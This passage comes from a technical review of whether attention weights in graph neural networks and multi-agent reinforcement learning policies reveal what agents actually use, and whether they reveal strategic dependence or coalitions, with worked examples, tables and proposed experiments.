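The last two rows give the chance that a method ranks a relevant link above an irrelevant one, where guessing would give 0.5. In Infection, the GATv2 network classified 99.9% of test nodes correctly, so it must have used information that travelled along the true paths. Yet its averaged weights identified those paths slightly worse than guessing. This is strong evidence against using averaged weights to infer what a deep network uses.

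Following the paths mattered more in deeper networks. On Cora, the full method gave a correlation of 0.85 with two layers and 0.86 with three. Adding up a link's weights along the paths without multiplying by the later weights gave 0.77 and 0.64.

GATv2 is better than the original layer at representing alliances because it can let each agent rank a different partner first, but its attention weights are harder to use as explanations. Across seven datasets, GATT's correlation with the drop in confidence was between 0.69 and 0.88 for the original layer and between 0.03 and 0.27 for GATv2. Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to the original layer's fixed ranking of senders, which makes its weights more predictable.

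Their way of weakening a link may also affect these results. They set the link's score to 0 before the softmax, to avoid giving the network a graph unlike those it had trained on. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a score of 0 doesn't necessarily give a small weight. If B, C and D have equal scores, each has a weight of one third. When those scores are all 10, setting B's to 0 reduces its weight to almost nothing, but when they are all 0, doing so changes nothing. If B's score is negative, setting it to 0 increases B's weight.

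GATT also gives no new information when there is only one attention layer, because each link then appears once, with no later weights to multiply by, and its score is the raw attention weight. Even with several layers, the method leaves out the length of each message vector and any path that bypasses the attention layers.

### Deleting a link or silencing its message

In the example with B and D, how much B seems to matter depends on how an analyst removes it. If the analyst deletes B's link to A, D's weight rises to 1 and A still receives 4, so B seems irrelevant. If the analyst instead sets B's message to zero and keeps the weights, A receives only D's contribution, 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so B seems essential.

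Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, showed that setting a link's message to zero is equivalent to removing the link if a zero message has no effect on how the network combines messages and removing one link leaves the coefficients on the others unchanged. A plain sum of messages meets both conditions, but softmax attention fails the second because removing a sender increases the weights on those that remain.

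The researchers tested this on nine datasets in which a network classifies whole graphs, such as molecules. For each combination of dataset and network, they ranked the links once by deletion and once by silencing. They then removed up to half the links in the order of each ranking, using both methods, and measured how much the output changed.

In the nine tests of networks that use plain sums, the two removal methods agreed to within 0.00001. In 10 of the 11 usable tests of GATv2 and a network that weights messages by the number of links, the comparison between the rankings depended on the removal method. In nine of them, each ranking did better under the method used to build it. A researcher can therefore make one explanation look better than another by choosing how to remove links.

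For agents, the way the network handles a lost message can help decide which test to use. If B's radio fails and A's network drops B from its list of neighbours, deletion is the right test. If the network keeps B on the list and fills the missing message with zeros, silencing is closer to what would happen. In the example, the two tests together show that A's input contains B's message but that D can replace it.

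A different measure counts how many links an analyst must remove before the network changes its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) removes links in order of importance and stops at the first change, or at a fixed limit. For an agent, the answer would be its chosen action. This measure would detect the duplicate in our example, because removing B alone has no effect, but removing D as well takes away the message.

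Learned weights can identify influential neighbours, but how well they do so depends on the network and the data. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) tests a network that adds up separate contributions, which makes its output easier to break down. On one dataset, removing the neighbour with the largest weight reduced the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as removing a random neighbour. The ratio fell to 3.0 when the researchers removed ten neighbours, and the effect was weaker on another dataset.

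### When attention is the only route to the policy

A designer can avoid the bypass problem by making all the relevant information pass through attention. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) did this for a single agent playing Atari games. Four attention heads each weighted every location in the processed image and compressed the whole image into one short vector. The policy had no other access to the current image, although it also had a memory and received the previous action and reward.

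The researchers tested the weights in three ways:

- **Removing small weights.** They set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero and rescaled the rest. Performance did not fall in any of the four games they tried.
- **Blurring the picture.** They blurred one small area at a time and measured how much the policy changed. In the example they show, the sensitive areas matched one head's attention well. Another head matched the areas that affected the agent's estimate of future reward.
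- **Adding an object.** They inserted a fish into the image in Seaquest at a place and time that never occurred in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish did not disappear, because it wasn't part of the actual game, and the agent turned back and fired again.

The first test shows that the agent could play without the areas that received little attention, but it doesn't show that the larger weights are in the right proportions. The other tests give better evidence because they compare attention with the effect of changing the input. They still leave some doubt about location. The image passes through convolutional layers and a memory before attention, so the vector at one location can contain information from nearby locations and earlier frames.

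The same tests would be easy to run on a team of agents. Researchers could set an agent's small attention weights to zero while it plays. They could also change one teammate's observation and compare the change in the agent's action with its attention weight on that teammate.

### Testing explanations of robot teams

Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested attention weights directly in multi-agent policies. They trained teams of three, four and five simulated robots on three cooperative tasks:

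- **Blind navigation.** Each robot must reach its own goal without hitting the others. It knows its own position, velocity and goal but cannot sense its teammates.
- **Blind passage.** The team must go through a narrow gap in a wall and return to formation on the other side.
- **Blind discovery.** At least two robots must meet at a hidden landmark. Each knows its own position and velocity, and whether the landmark is within its sensing range.

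Each policy encoded the robots' observations, passed them through a single GATv2 layer and used the result to choose actions. Each robot attended to every robot, including itself. As the researchers describe the network, a robot's own observation could affect its actions only through the attention layer. The critic was an ordinary network without attention.

The researchers compared three methods for explaining the trained policies. GraphMask keeps or drops each link to find the smallest set that keeps the output close to the original. GNNExplainer gives each link a value between 0 and 1, chosen to preserve as much information as possible about the original output. Attention Explainer uses the attention weights themselves as the explanation.

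They used four measures of quality. Let F(G) be the policy's output with the full graph G, F(S) its output with only the explanation S, and F(G − S) its output with everything except the explanation:

- Positive fidelity is |F(G) − F(G − S)|. A large value means that the explanation contains something the policy needs.
- Negative fidelity is |F(G) − F(S)|. A small value means that the explanation is enough to reproduce the output.
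- Delta fidelity is positive fidelity minus negative fidelity, so higher is better.
- Unfaithfulness is 1 − exp(−KL), where KL measures how far the output distribution with the explanation differs from the original. It is 0 if the two are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

If a policy's output is 0.8 with all links, 0.7 with only the links in the explanation and 0.3 with only the other links, positive fidelity is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, negative fidelity is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 and delta fidelity is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

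The researchers ran 50 episodes for each condition. GNNExplainer tended to have the highest delta fidelity, followed by Attention Explainer, then GraphMask. GraphMask had the highest unfaithfulness, probably because it cannot represent partial dependence. Attention Explainer had slightly lower unfaithfulness than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and slightly higher in the other four.

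By that measure, the raw weights did about as well as a method designed to explain graph networks. This is some of the best evidence that attention weights show what a multi-agent policy uses, but the case was favourable. The network had a single attention layer with no bypass, and the robots needed one another's information to do the tasks.

### Training the weights to be concentrated

Kailas and colleagues then tried to make the weights better explanations by changing how the policies learned. They added a penalty to the training loss:

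new loss = usual loss + λH(α)

Here H(α) is the entropy of the attention weights, and λ, the strength of the penalty, was 10 for navigation and 50 for the other tasks. The penalty encourages each robot to concentrate on a few senders.

Attention Explainer improved on every measure, enough to outperform GNNExplainer on all three tasks at every team size. GraphMask's unfaithfulness score improved, but its delta fidelity did not, because its positive fidelity worsened as its negative fidelity improved. GNNExplainer's results were mixed.

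Attention Explainer's advantage was less reliable when the researchers applied navigation policies to teams larger than those used in training. As team size increased, Attention Explainer was better at some sizes and GNNExplainer at others. The penalty had concentrated attention only in the situations the policies had trained on, and this effect may have weakened in larger teams.

Kailas and colleagues report little or no loss in task performance. That is a fair description of navigation, but the other tasks had larger changes in both directions:

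| Task and team size | Measure | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 5 robots | Robots that reached their goals | 80% | 90% |
| Passage, 3 robots | Episodes without collisions between robots | 30% | 69% |
| Passage, 4 robots | Episodes without collisions between robots | 58% | 32% |
| Passage, 4 robots | Robots that reached their goals | 69% | 100% |
| Passage, 4 robots | Average reward | 44.5 | 32.1 |
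| Discovery, 4 robots | Steps to find the landmark | 95 | 135 |

Results varied widely between episodes, especially in discovery, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But the four-robot passage team clearly behaved differently with the penalty. More robots reached their goals, while collisions became more common and the average reward fell.

### Does lower entropy separate the explanation from the rest?

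The researchers also give a theoretical argument for the penalty. They treat the attention weights as the explanation and 1 minus each weight as everything else, and measure the distance between the two:

D = Σ |α − (1 − α)| = Σ |2α − 1|

They argue that lowering entropy increases D, which should make the explanation more necessary and more sufficient. Their reason is that D is lowest, and entropy highest, when all the weights are equal.

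For one receiver with five senders, equal weights of 0.2 give D = 5 × 0.6 = 3.0. The weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) are more concentrated, but they give

0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 3.0

The distance has not changed. If no weight exceeds one half, every term is 1 − 2α, and since the five weights sum to 1, D is always 5 − 2 = 3. If one weight m exceeds one half, D rises to 4m + 1, however the remaining weight is divided among the other four.

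D can even fall as entropy falls:

| Weights | Entropy | D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.61 | 3.0 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.42 | 3.0 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 3.0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

Going from the third row to the fourth lowers the entropy but also reduces D. Two functions can both be convex and have their minimum at the same point without rising together elsewhere, so the general claim doesn't follow. The claim does hold when all the weight is on one sender. Kailas and colleagues acknowledge that D is flat around equal weights, and give this as a reason to train with entropy instead. But the flat region includes every set of weights in which none exceeds one half.

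A larger D also does not mean that an explanation is more accurate, because the last row would have the same D whichever sender received the weight of 1. Each robot was one of its own senders, so it could also reduce its entropy to zero by attending only to itself. The penalty does not discourage this, although the task reward does when robots need to communicate.

### What the fidelity scores reward

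The improvement in fidelity may also come partly from the arithmetic used to apply the explanations. According to Di Mauro and colleagues, the version of GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library, multiplies each message by the explanation's value after the network has computed its attention weights. Kailas and colleagues used this library but do not specify at what point in the calculation they applied their explanations.

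Suppose Attention Explainer's values enter in the same way. A message with weight α would then count as α × α in the explanation and α × (1 − α) in everything else. If five senders all send A the number 1, A receives 1 whatever its weights are. Applying the fidelity measures directly to what A receives gives:

| A's weights | From the explanation | From everything else | Delta fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
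| 0.2 each | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 0.6 and four of 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 1 and four of 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the attention weights are exactly the shares the layer uses, and A receives the same total, yet delta fidelity rises from −0.6 to 1. Evenly spread attention gets a lower score even when the weights correctly describe what the layer uses. Training a policy to concentrate its attention would therefore improve the score without making the description more accurate.

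Concentrated weights can also make a policy easier to explain. If robot A gives robot B a weight of 1 in a single-layer network without a bypass, A cannot use a message from anyone else. The scores don't distinguish this benefit from the arithmetic effect. One test would be to shuffle each robot's weights among the senders and score them again as an explanation of the unchanged policy. Shuffling keeps the weights equally concentrated but assigns them to the wrong robots, so accurate weights should score much better.

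### Policies that nobody has tested

The experiments on robot teams do not show whether attention weights remain useful when agents exchange several rounds of messages, which is where Shin and colleagues found averaged weights misleading. All the robots were on the same side, so the experiments also do not show whether an explanation could identify a rival whose behaviour strongly affects a policy's decisions. No later study seems to have repeated the comparison on deeper multi-agent networks or in mixed-motive games.

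There was also no independent record of which robot's information each policy needed. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend analysing trained networks directly, without restricting their design, but warn that reliable evaluation is a priority because the correct explanations are not known. Synthetic tasks such as Infection can help, and Rover-Tower, where the pairs are known, could do the same for agents. Researchers would still have to check that a trained rover uses its tower's signal, for example by changing the signal and watching where the rover goes.

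Another limit of the entropy penalty is that it works by training a new policy. In the four-robot passage task, the new policy's success and collision rates differed from those of the original. The new policy's attention weights might accurately explain its own actions, but an engineer could not use them to find out why a robot running the original policy had crashed.

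## Whether the weights match strategic dependence in the game

An attention weight can be a poor guide to who depends on whom in the game, even if it correctly shows what a trained network uses. A network may give a large weight to an agent whose actions don't matter, or a small weight to one whose actions matter a great deal.

Suppose agent A must open one of two doors. A treasure worth 10 lies behind one of them, and each door is equally likely. Agent B is a lookout that can see the treasure, and an attention layer automatically passes B's observation to A. B's own actions are to stand or sit. A's payoffs are:

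| | Treasure left, B stands | Treasure left, B sits | Treasure right, B stands | Treasure right, B sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A opens left | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A opens right | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With B's observation, A always gets 10. Without it, A has to guess and gets 5 on average, so training should lead A to attend to B. But once the treasure's position is fixed, B's action changes neither A's payoff nor A's best action, so A has no strategic dependence on what B does. (This would change if B could choose what to report, as the towers in Rover-Tower choose their signals. A false report would then cost A 10.)

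In the second case, A's partner C holds a position that is worth 10 to A:

| | C holds | C leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A works | 12 | 2 |
| A rests | 10 | 0 |

Working is A's best action whatever C does, so A's policy can ignore C's messages. If C always holds, a critic can also predict A's reward without any data about C. Training therefore doesn't push either network to attend to C, even though A would lose 10 if C left.

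Fidelity tests would not reveal a problem in either case, because A's action changes with B's message but not with C's, which is consistent with the weights. To find out whether the weights match strategic dependence, researchers have to change what agents do in the game and measure the effect on payoffs or best actions.

### Effects on another agent's behaviour

The social influence measure of Jaques and colleagues concerns behaviour. The influence of agent j's action on agent i is

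D_KL[ p(aᵢ | aⱼ, sᵢ) ‖ Σ p(aᵢ | ãⱼ, sᵢ) p(ãⱼ | sᵢ) ]

Here sᵢ is i's own situation, and the sum averages i's policy over the actions ãⱼ that j might have taken. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are.

Suppose j moves half the time, and i turns right with probability 0.9 if j moves and 0.1 if it stays. The average is 0.5, so when j moves its influence is

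0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

Oliehoek and colleagues classify this as influence based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

The score depends on how often j takes each action as well as on how i reacts. If j always moves, the average is also 0.9 and the score is 0, even if i would have acted very differently had j stayed. An agent as reliable as C therefore scores 0. The formula also leaves out rewards, so a reaction that doesn't lower i's reward counts as much as one that spares i a large loss.

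A more recent measure, Intended Cooperation Values, spreads credit over a whole team. Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the Shapley value to measure how each agent's action affects its teammates' decisions. Agents choose their actions simultaneously, but the method applies the actions one at a time in a random order σ. After applying agent i's action, it recalculates the policies of the agents that come later in the order:

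Φᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ Σ_σ w × [ν(after i's action) − ν(before i's action)]

T is the number of time steps, and w gives equal weight to every order in which at least one agent follows i. ν can be the later agents' estimated future reward, the similarity between their policies and i's, or their certainty. One agent's certainty is log |A| − H, where |A| is the number of available actions and H is the entropy of its policy. If a teammate goes from choosing among four actions with equal probability to choosing one with probability 0.85 and the others with 0.05 each, its certainty rises from 0 to 0.80.

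Selmonaj and colleagues asked whether agents' certainty about what to do could stand in for reward when no reward estimate is available. It did so reasonably well in a foraging game where all the agents must surround the same apple and load it together. When one agent moved to a cell beside an apple, its teammates' certainty and estimated rewards both rose.

In a game of tag, the prey became more certain what to do as predators approached, presumably because it had to flee, but its estimated reward fell.

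The method also misses C's contribution. If C holds its position by standing still, its action leaves the state unchanged, so ν is the same before and after and C gets no credit. This is true even when ν is A's estimated reward, because the formula compares ν after C's action with ν before it, rather than with what ν would have been if C had left.

### Effects on states and payoffs

*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* gives formulas for two further kinds of influence. The first measures how much agent 1 affects what happens to agent 2:

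E[log p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) − log p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂)]

Here s₂′ is agent 2's next state, and E is the average over the situations that arise in play. The first probability is conditional on agent 1's state and action, and the second is not. If agent 1 holds a door open half the time, and agent 2 can get through only when it does, the influence is log 1 − log 0.5 = 0.69. The score is the same whether the room behind the door contains treasure or is empty.

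The second formula, the value of interaction, adds rewards:

E[Q₂(s, a, s₂′) − Q̄₂(s₂, a₂, s₂′)]

Q₂ is agent 2's expected reward given both agents' states and actions, and Q̄₂ is the same quantity averaged over what agent 1 might have been doing. The paper states that the value of interaction is 0 only when agent 1 affects neither agent 2's transitions nor its rewards.

A one-step example shows that this is wrong. Suppose agent 1 holds the door half the time, and agent 2 gets 10 when it does and 0 when it doesn't. Q̄₂ is 5, so the difference is +5 when agent 1 holds the door and −5 when it doesn't, and the average difference is 0. The signed influence scores of Tacchetti and colleagues cancel in the same way. The formula can still be useful as a training signal, because it rewards agent 1 more when it helps. To measure dependence, a researcher would have to average the absolute values of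 the differences instead.

Influence can also act through an object in the environment. Han, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Credit Assignment and Focused Exploration for Sparse-reward Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured which parts of the state each action affects. An action aᵢ influences part k of the state if

I(Δsᵏ; aᵢ | a₋ᵢ) > δ

The left side is the mutual information between the action and the change in that part of the state, given the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ. In the researchers' example, walking changes an agent's own location, while pressing changes a button. If the team earns a reward because someone pressed the button, the method credits the agent that pressed it, not those that were walking. The threshold δ has no natural value, and the researchers tuned it. A list of affected objects also does not show how much any change is worth to another agent.

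The measure closest to strategic dependence comes from Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They define the impact of agent i on agent j in state s as

U = max Qⱼ(s, a₋ᵢ, aᵢ) − min Qⱼ(s, a₋ᵢ, aᵢ)

Qⱼ is agent j's expected long-term reward. The maximum and minimum are taken over agent i's possible actions while the other agents' current actions stay fixed. Pieroth and colleagues average U over all situations that arise in play to get a total impact, or over the actions taken in one state to get a state impact.

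In the partner case, U is 12 − 2 = 10, and it stays 10 however rarely C leaves. U is 0 for whether the lookout stands or sits. But the proof that estimates of total impact converge assumes that every agent takes every action with some positive probability, because actions that never occur provide no data. C would therefore have to leave occasionally for anyone to learn from play what effect its departure has. The model also assumes that every agent can see the full state, which would make a lookout unnecessary.

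The estimated impact is off by at most twice the largest error in the estimated Qⱼ. When an agent has no real impact, these errors mostly make the estimate too high. For example, if the agent's two actions are both worth 5 to agent j but are estimated at 4.9 and 5.2, its estimated impact is 0.3 instead of 0. In random games with five agents, where the researchers could calculate the correct answers, the error remaining after training was largest when few agents depended on one another.

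They then tested the measure in a game where they had set the dependencies themselves. Three agents collected coins on a 10-by-10 grid and earned 1 for each. If agent 1 took a coin belonging to agent 2 or 3, the owner lost 2. Agent 3 also lost 2 if agent 2 took one of its coins. Nobody could penalize agent 1. The estimates matched this structure. Agent 1 had a large impact on everyone, agent 2 on itself and agent 3, and agent 3 mainly on itself.

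This is good evidence that researchers can recover payoff dependence from play without knowing the rules. However, U measures dependence only in payoff, not in best action. Like an attention weight, it has no sign, so it cannot distinguish an ally from a rival. It also measures the effect of changing only one action, after which all agents return to their usual policies. If C's absence lowers A's payoff by 1 per step and C can return immediately, the measured impact is about 1, even if A would lose far more from C leaving permanently.

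### Tracing a fault through a team

Researchers can also check a measure of influence by introducing a fault into one agent, because they then know where the trouble started. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, attacked one agent at a time by making it take bad actions, then tried to identify the attacked agent from what followed. The first agent to behave oddly may not be the source, since a teammate's reaction can be more dramatic than the small deviation that caused it.

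Their method has two stages:

1. It slightly disturbs each agent's observation and measures how far the policy's response departs from a straight-line prediction. A large departure means that small changes in what the agent sees could sharply change what it does. The first agent to exceed its normal range becomes the suspect.
2. It uses the critic to look for an earlier source. Let g be the rate at which the critic's estimate for agent i changes with agent j's action, and H the matrix of second derivatives. If gᵀHg is positive, the method treats j's deviations as amplified at i. It then moves from the suspect to the agent with the strongest amplified deviations, and repeats this until it finds no stronger source.

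The tests used two training algorithms on Simple Spread, in which three or five agents divide a set of landmarks among themselves, and on a StarCraft battle with three agents. The full method identified the correct agent in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases. Guessing would be right 33% of the time with three agents and 20% with five.

Most of this accuracy comes from the first stage, which examines each policy separately and so does not measure influence between agents. That stage alone was right in 84.0% to 99.1% of cases, and the second added between 0.3 and 4.7 percentage points. Even in the second stage, the strength of a link depends on how abnormal agent j's own policy is, and the critic only determines which time steps count.

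Shefin and colleagues also tested the critic's influence scores by attacking agents. For each pair, they attacked the sender once when the critic scored its influence on the receiver as large and amplifying, and once when the critic scored it as small. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the attack at high influence had the greater effect. About 50% would be expected by chance.

| Game | Training algorithm | Longer instability | Larger loss of reward |
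|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 77.7% | 48.4% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 74.0% | 62.3% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 71.3% | 51.2% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 82.4% | 56.6% |
| StarCraft | MADDPG | 54.5% | 47.7% |
| StarCraft | HATRPO | 59.7% | 52.7% |

The researchers present the gap between the last two columns as a strength of their instability measure, which they say detects vulnerability that reward misses. But the gap is also a reason for caution about treating the scores as a measure of strategic dependence. The scores were fairly good at predicting when an attack would unsettle other agents in Simple Spread, but in most settings they were little better than chance at predicting when it would reduce reward more.

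These scores come from a critic's derivatives, not from attention weights. But a critic is trained to predict reward, so one might expect its influence scores to predict reward losses especially well. If they don't, there is little reason to assume that attention weights inside a critic would.

### Designing games that reveal coalitions

Payoff dependence alone does not identify allies. A direct way to find them is to offer an agent an option that only an ally would choose. *Learning Coalition Structures with Games* (Xu, Ling and Fang, 2023) introduced the problem of recovering a hidden coalition structure by designing games and watching how the agents play. The observer learns only whether a proposed set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, and needs on the order of n log n games to recover the structure among n agents. *Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2024) lets the observer see which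 agents want to deviate from the proposal, which reduces the number of games to about log₂ n.

The basic game asks whether agent j is allied with agent i. Only j has a choice, and the observer proposes that it defect:

| | Payoff to i | Payoff to j | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| j cooperates | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| j defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that cares only about its own payoff will defect. If i and j share their rewards, cooperating raises their combined reward by 1, so j deviates from the proposal.

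The observer can combine many of these games into one by adding up the payoffs. An agent then deviates if at least one of the agents in its part of the game is an ally. Each agent goes through a binary search for its lowest-numbered ally, and all the searches run at the same time. With the hidden structure {A,B}, {C,D}, the search takes three rounds:

| Round | B's possible allies in the game | C's | D's | Who deviates |
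|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, B | A, B, C | B and D |
| 2 | none | none | A | Nobody |
| 3 | none | none | B | Nobody |

In the first round, B deviates, which shows that it is allied with A. C does not deviate, which shows that it is allied with neither A nor B. D has an ally among A, B and C, and the next two rounds rule out A and B, so D is allied with C. Three games are enough to identify the correct structure among the fifteen possible ones.

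In general, the method needs at most log₂ n + 2 rounds, or 11 for a thousand agents. Xu and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, because each round gives at most n yes-or-no answers and distinguishing all possible structures takes about n log₂ n of them.

An observer that cannot choose the payoffs freely may need more rounds. In an online auction, for example, it can set a different minimum price for each bidder. Suppose i values an item at 1 but faces a minimum price of 1, so it has nothing to gain. Bidder j values the item at 0 but could buy it for nothing. j has a reason to bid only if the two are allied, because it can then pass the item to i. An auction has only one winner, so this method takes up to (1 + log₂ n)(1 + c) + 1 rounds, where n is the number of bidders and c is the size of the largest coalition. With 1,024 bidders in coalitions of at most three, the maximum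 is 45 rounds.

The guarantees rest on strong assumptions:

- Every agent belongs to exactly one coalition, which does not change during the test.
- Members know one another, choose their actions together and maximise the sum of their rewards.
- Each coalition responds optimally to the strategies proposed for everyone else.
- The observer sees every agent's wish to deviate, without error.

Xu and colleagues leave open what happens when coalitions change, observations are noisy or incomplete, agents make mistakes, or agents know about the test and respond strategically.

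These assumptions fit a cartel better than a group of learning agents. In Gifting, two players can sustain an alliance by swapping chips, but each still earns its own reward. If the observer gave one player a single chance to give up 1 so that the other gained 2, that player would do best to refuse, and the test would classify the two as unallied. The method therefore detects agents that pool their rewards but misses those that help each other because they expect something in return.

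The method is also hard to apply to trained policies. A policy network chooses actions from observations, so an agent that learned to play StarCraft cannot read a new payoff table. The designer would have to retrain it on each new game, which might change the alliances, or use agents that can adapt to new rules. Still, the method defines an alliance by what agents would give up for each other, which attention weights do not measure.

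### Checks from traffic and pedestrian prediction

Researchers who predict how road users move have been able to compare what a model uses with human judgements about who affected whom. For *Causal Agents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues had five people watch each 20-second recording from Waymo's self-driving vehicles and mark every car, cyclist or pedestrian that affected the vehicle's driving. An agent counted as relevant if any of the five marked it, and on average only 13% of agents met this criterion.

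The researchers then deleted agents from the input of several prediction models. Each model proposed six paths for the vehicle, and its error was the average distance between the real path and the closest of the six. The table shows how much the error changed in a typical scene, up or down, averaged over the models:

| Agents deleted | Average size of the change in error |
|---|---|
| All the relevant agents | 0.145 m |
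| All the irrelevant agents | 0.131 m |
| As many irrelevant agents as there were relevant ones | 0.051 m |

The models' predictions partly reflected which agents mattered, since deleting relevant agents had nearly three times the effect of deleting the same number of irrelevant ones. But deleting all the irrelevant agents changed the error by 25% to 38% of its original size, although the labellers thought none of them had affected the vehicle. For the attention-based models, Wayformer and Scene Transformer, the change was 26% to 35%.

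Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models use other vehicles to work out where the road goes, even though they also receive a map. A row of parked cars can show the direction of a lane without influencing anyone's driving. If so, the parked cars are like the lookout, whose location is informative even though its actions are irrelevant. Another possible reason is that nearly empty scenes were rare in training and the models reacted to the unfamiliar input.

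The labels are an imperfect standard. Of the relevant agents, 24% were marked by only one of the five labellers. The labellers also did not have to follow chains of influence, so in a queue of cars they would mark only the car directly ahead, even if the first car's braking would eventually stop them all.

For pedestrians, neighbours may hardly matter to the prediction at all. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, used a form of Shapley value to measure how much each neighbour improved a model's accuracy. They also removed all the neighbours and measured the error again (the units differ between datasets):

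| Model | Data | Error with neighbours | Error without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | Pedestrians | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| PECNet | Campus paths | 9.29 | 9.28 |
| Trajectron++Edge | City traffic | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| PECNet | Basketball | 7.95 | 9.78 |
| Trajectron++Edge | Basketball | 4.78 | 7.49 |

On the first three datasets, almost all the useful information came from the target's own past movement, and a random agent from elsewhere contributed about as much as a real neighbour. PECNet uses attention to combine information about neighbours, so its weights on the campus data, like VAIN's in football, barely affected its accuracy. The same kinds of model did use information about neighbours in basketball, where players constantly react to one another. This shows that the models could learn about interactions, but doing so did little to improve their predictions on the commonly used test data.

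Makansi and colleagues warn that a low score does not prove that neighbours have no influence, since the model may have failed to learn that influence. A high score suggests real influence only if influence takes time to act and no unobserved factor affects both agents. The second condition often fails, for example when two pedestrians stop for the same traffic light.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether models use other agents because they measured different things. Makansi and colleagues measured average improvement in accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues deleted irrelevant agents and found that the average error of one model, MultiPath++, rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, while the error in a typical scene changed by 0.141 metres. The deletions made some predictions worse and others better, so most of the changes cancelled out in the average. A model's predictions can therefore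 change substantially in response to agents that hardly improve its accuracy.

*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) replaced human labels with simulation, which can replay a scene without one agent and record whether the target's path changes. It found that recent models were already partly robust to the removal of irrelevant agents but tended to underestimate the effect of relevant ones. Removing agents one at a time can miss those that duplicate each other's effect. Roelofs and colleagues give the example of two pedestrians blocking the same car.

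### A test that compares weights with interventions

*Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) suggests, as future work, using graph attention to learn how important each influencing agent is. Testing this idea requires both attention weights and measured effects from the same agents. Kailas and colleagues checked attention weights against a policy's output but not against payoffs. Pieroth and colleagues estimated effects on payoffs without using attention weights.

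A decisive test could combine the two approaches:

1. Train several teams from different starting points, in a game that includes lookouts, reliable partners and bystanders. The policies should have a single GATv2 layer and no path around it, so that the weights have the best chance of being faithful.
2. Save the state of the game at many moments, and record each receiver's weight on each sender.
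3. Replace a sender's message with one from another episode, and measure the change in the receiver's action probabilities.
4. Return to the saved state, change the sender's action instead, play on with the same random numbers, and measure the change in the receiver's reward.
5. Correlate the weights with each effect, separately for each receiver, and check whether they do better than a simple rule such as distance.

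Suppose A has three neighbours, and the results are:

| Sender | A's weight | A's loss without the message | Range of A's payoff over the sender's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookout | 0.90 | 5 | 0 |
| Partner | 0.05 | 0 | 10 |
| Bystander | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The weights have a correlation of 1 with the value of the messages and −0.5 with the payoff range. An experimenter who stopped after the third step would conclude that the weights are faithful, because only the fourth step shows that they identify the wrong agent.

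The fourth step can either keep A's actions fixed when C leaves, which measures A's direct loss, or let A react. The loss may be smaller if A can react, because A may find another way to earn the reward. Neither rule shows whether A's best action has changed. To test that, the researchers would need to retrain A against a partner that leaves and compare the new policy with the old one.

Testing whether the weights reflect alliances needs a separate experiment. Four agents could learn in pairs that share their rewards, first as {A,B} and {C,D}, and then, in a new training run, as {A,C} and {B,D}, with no change in what each agent can see. Another pair of runs would keep the alliances the same but change which agent has the useful view. If the largest weights follow the shared rewards in the first comparison and stay the same in the second, they are evidence of alliance. If they follow the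 useful view instead, they show where an agent gets its information, regardless of who its allies are.
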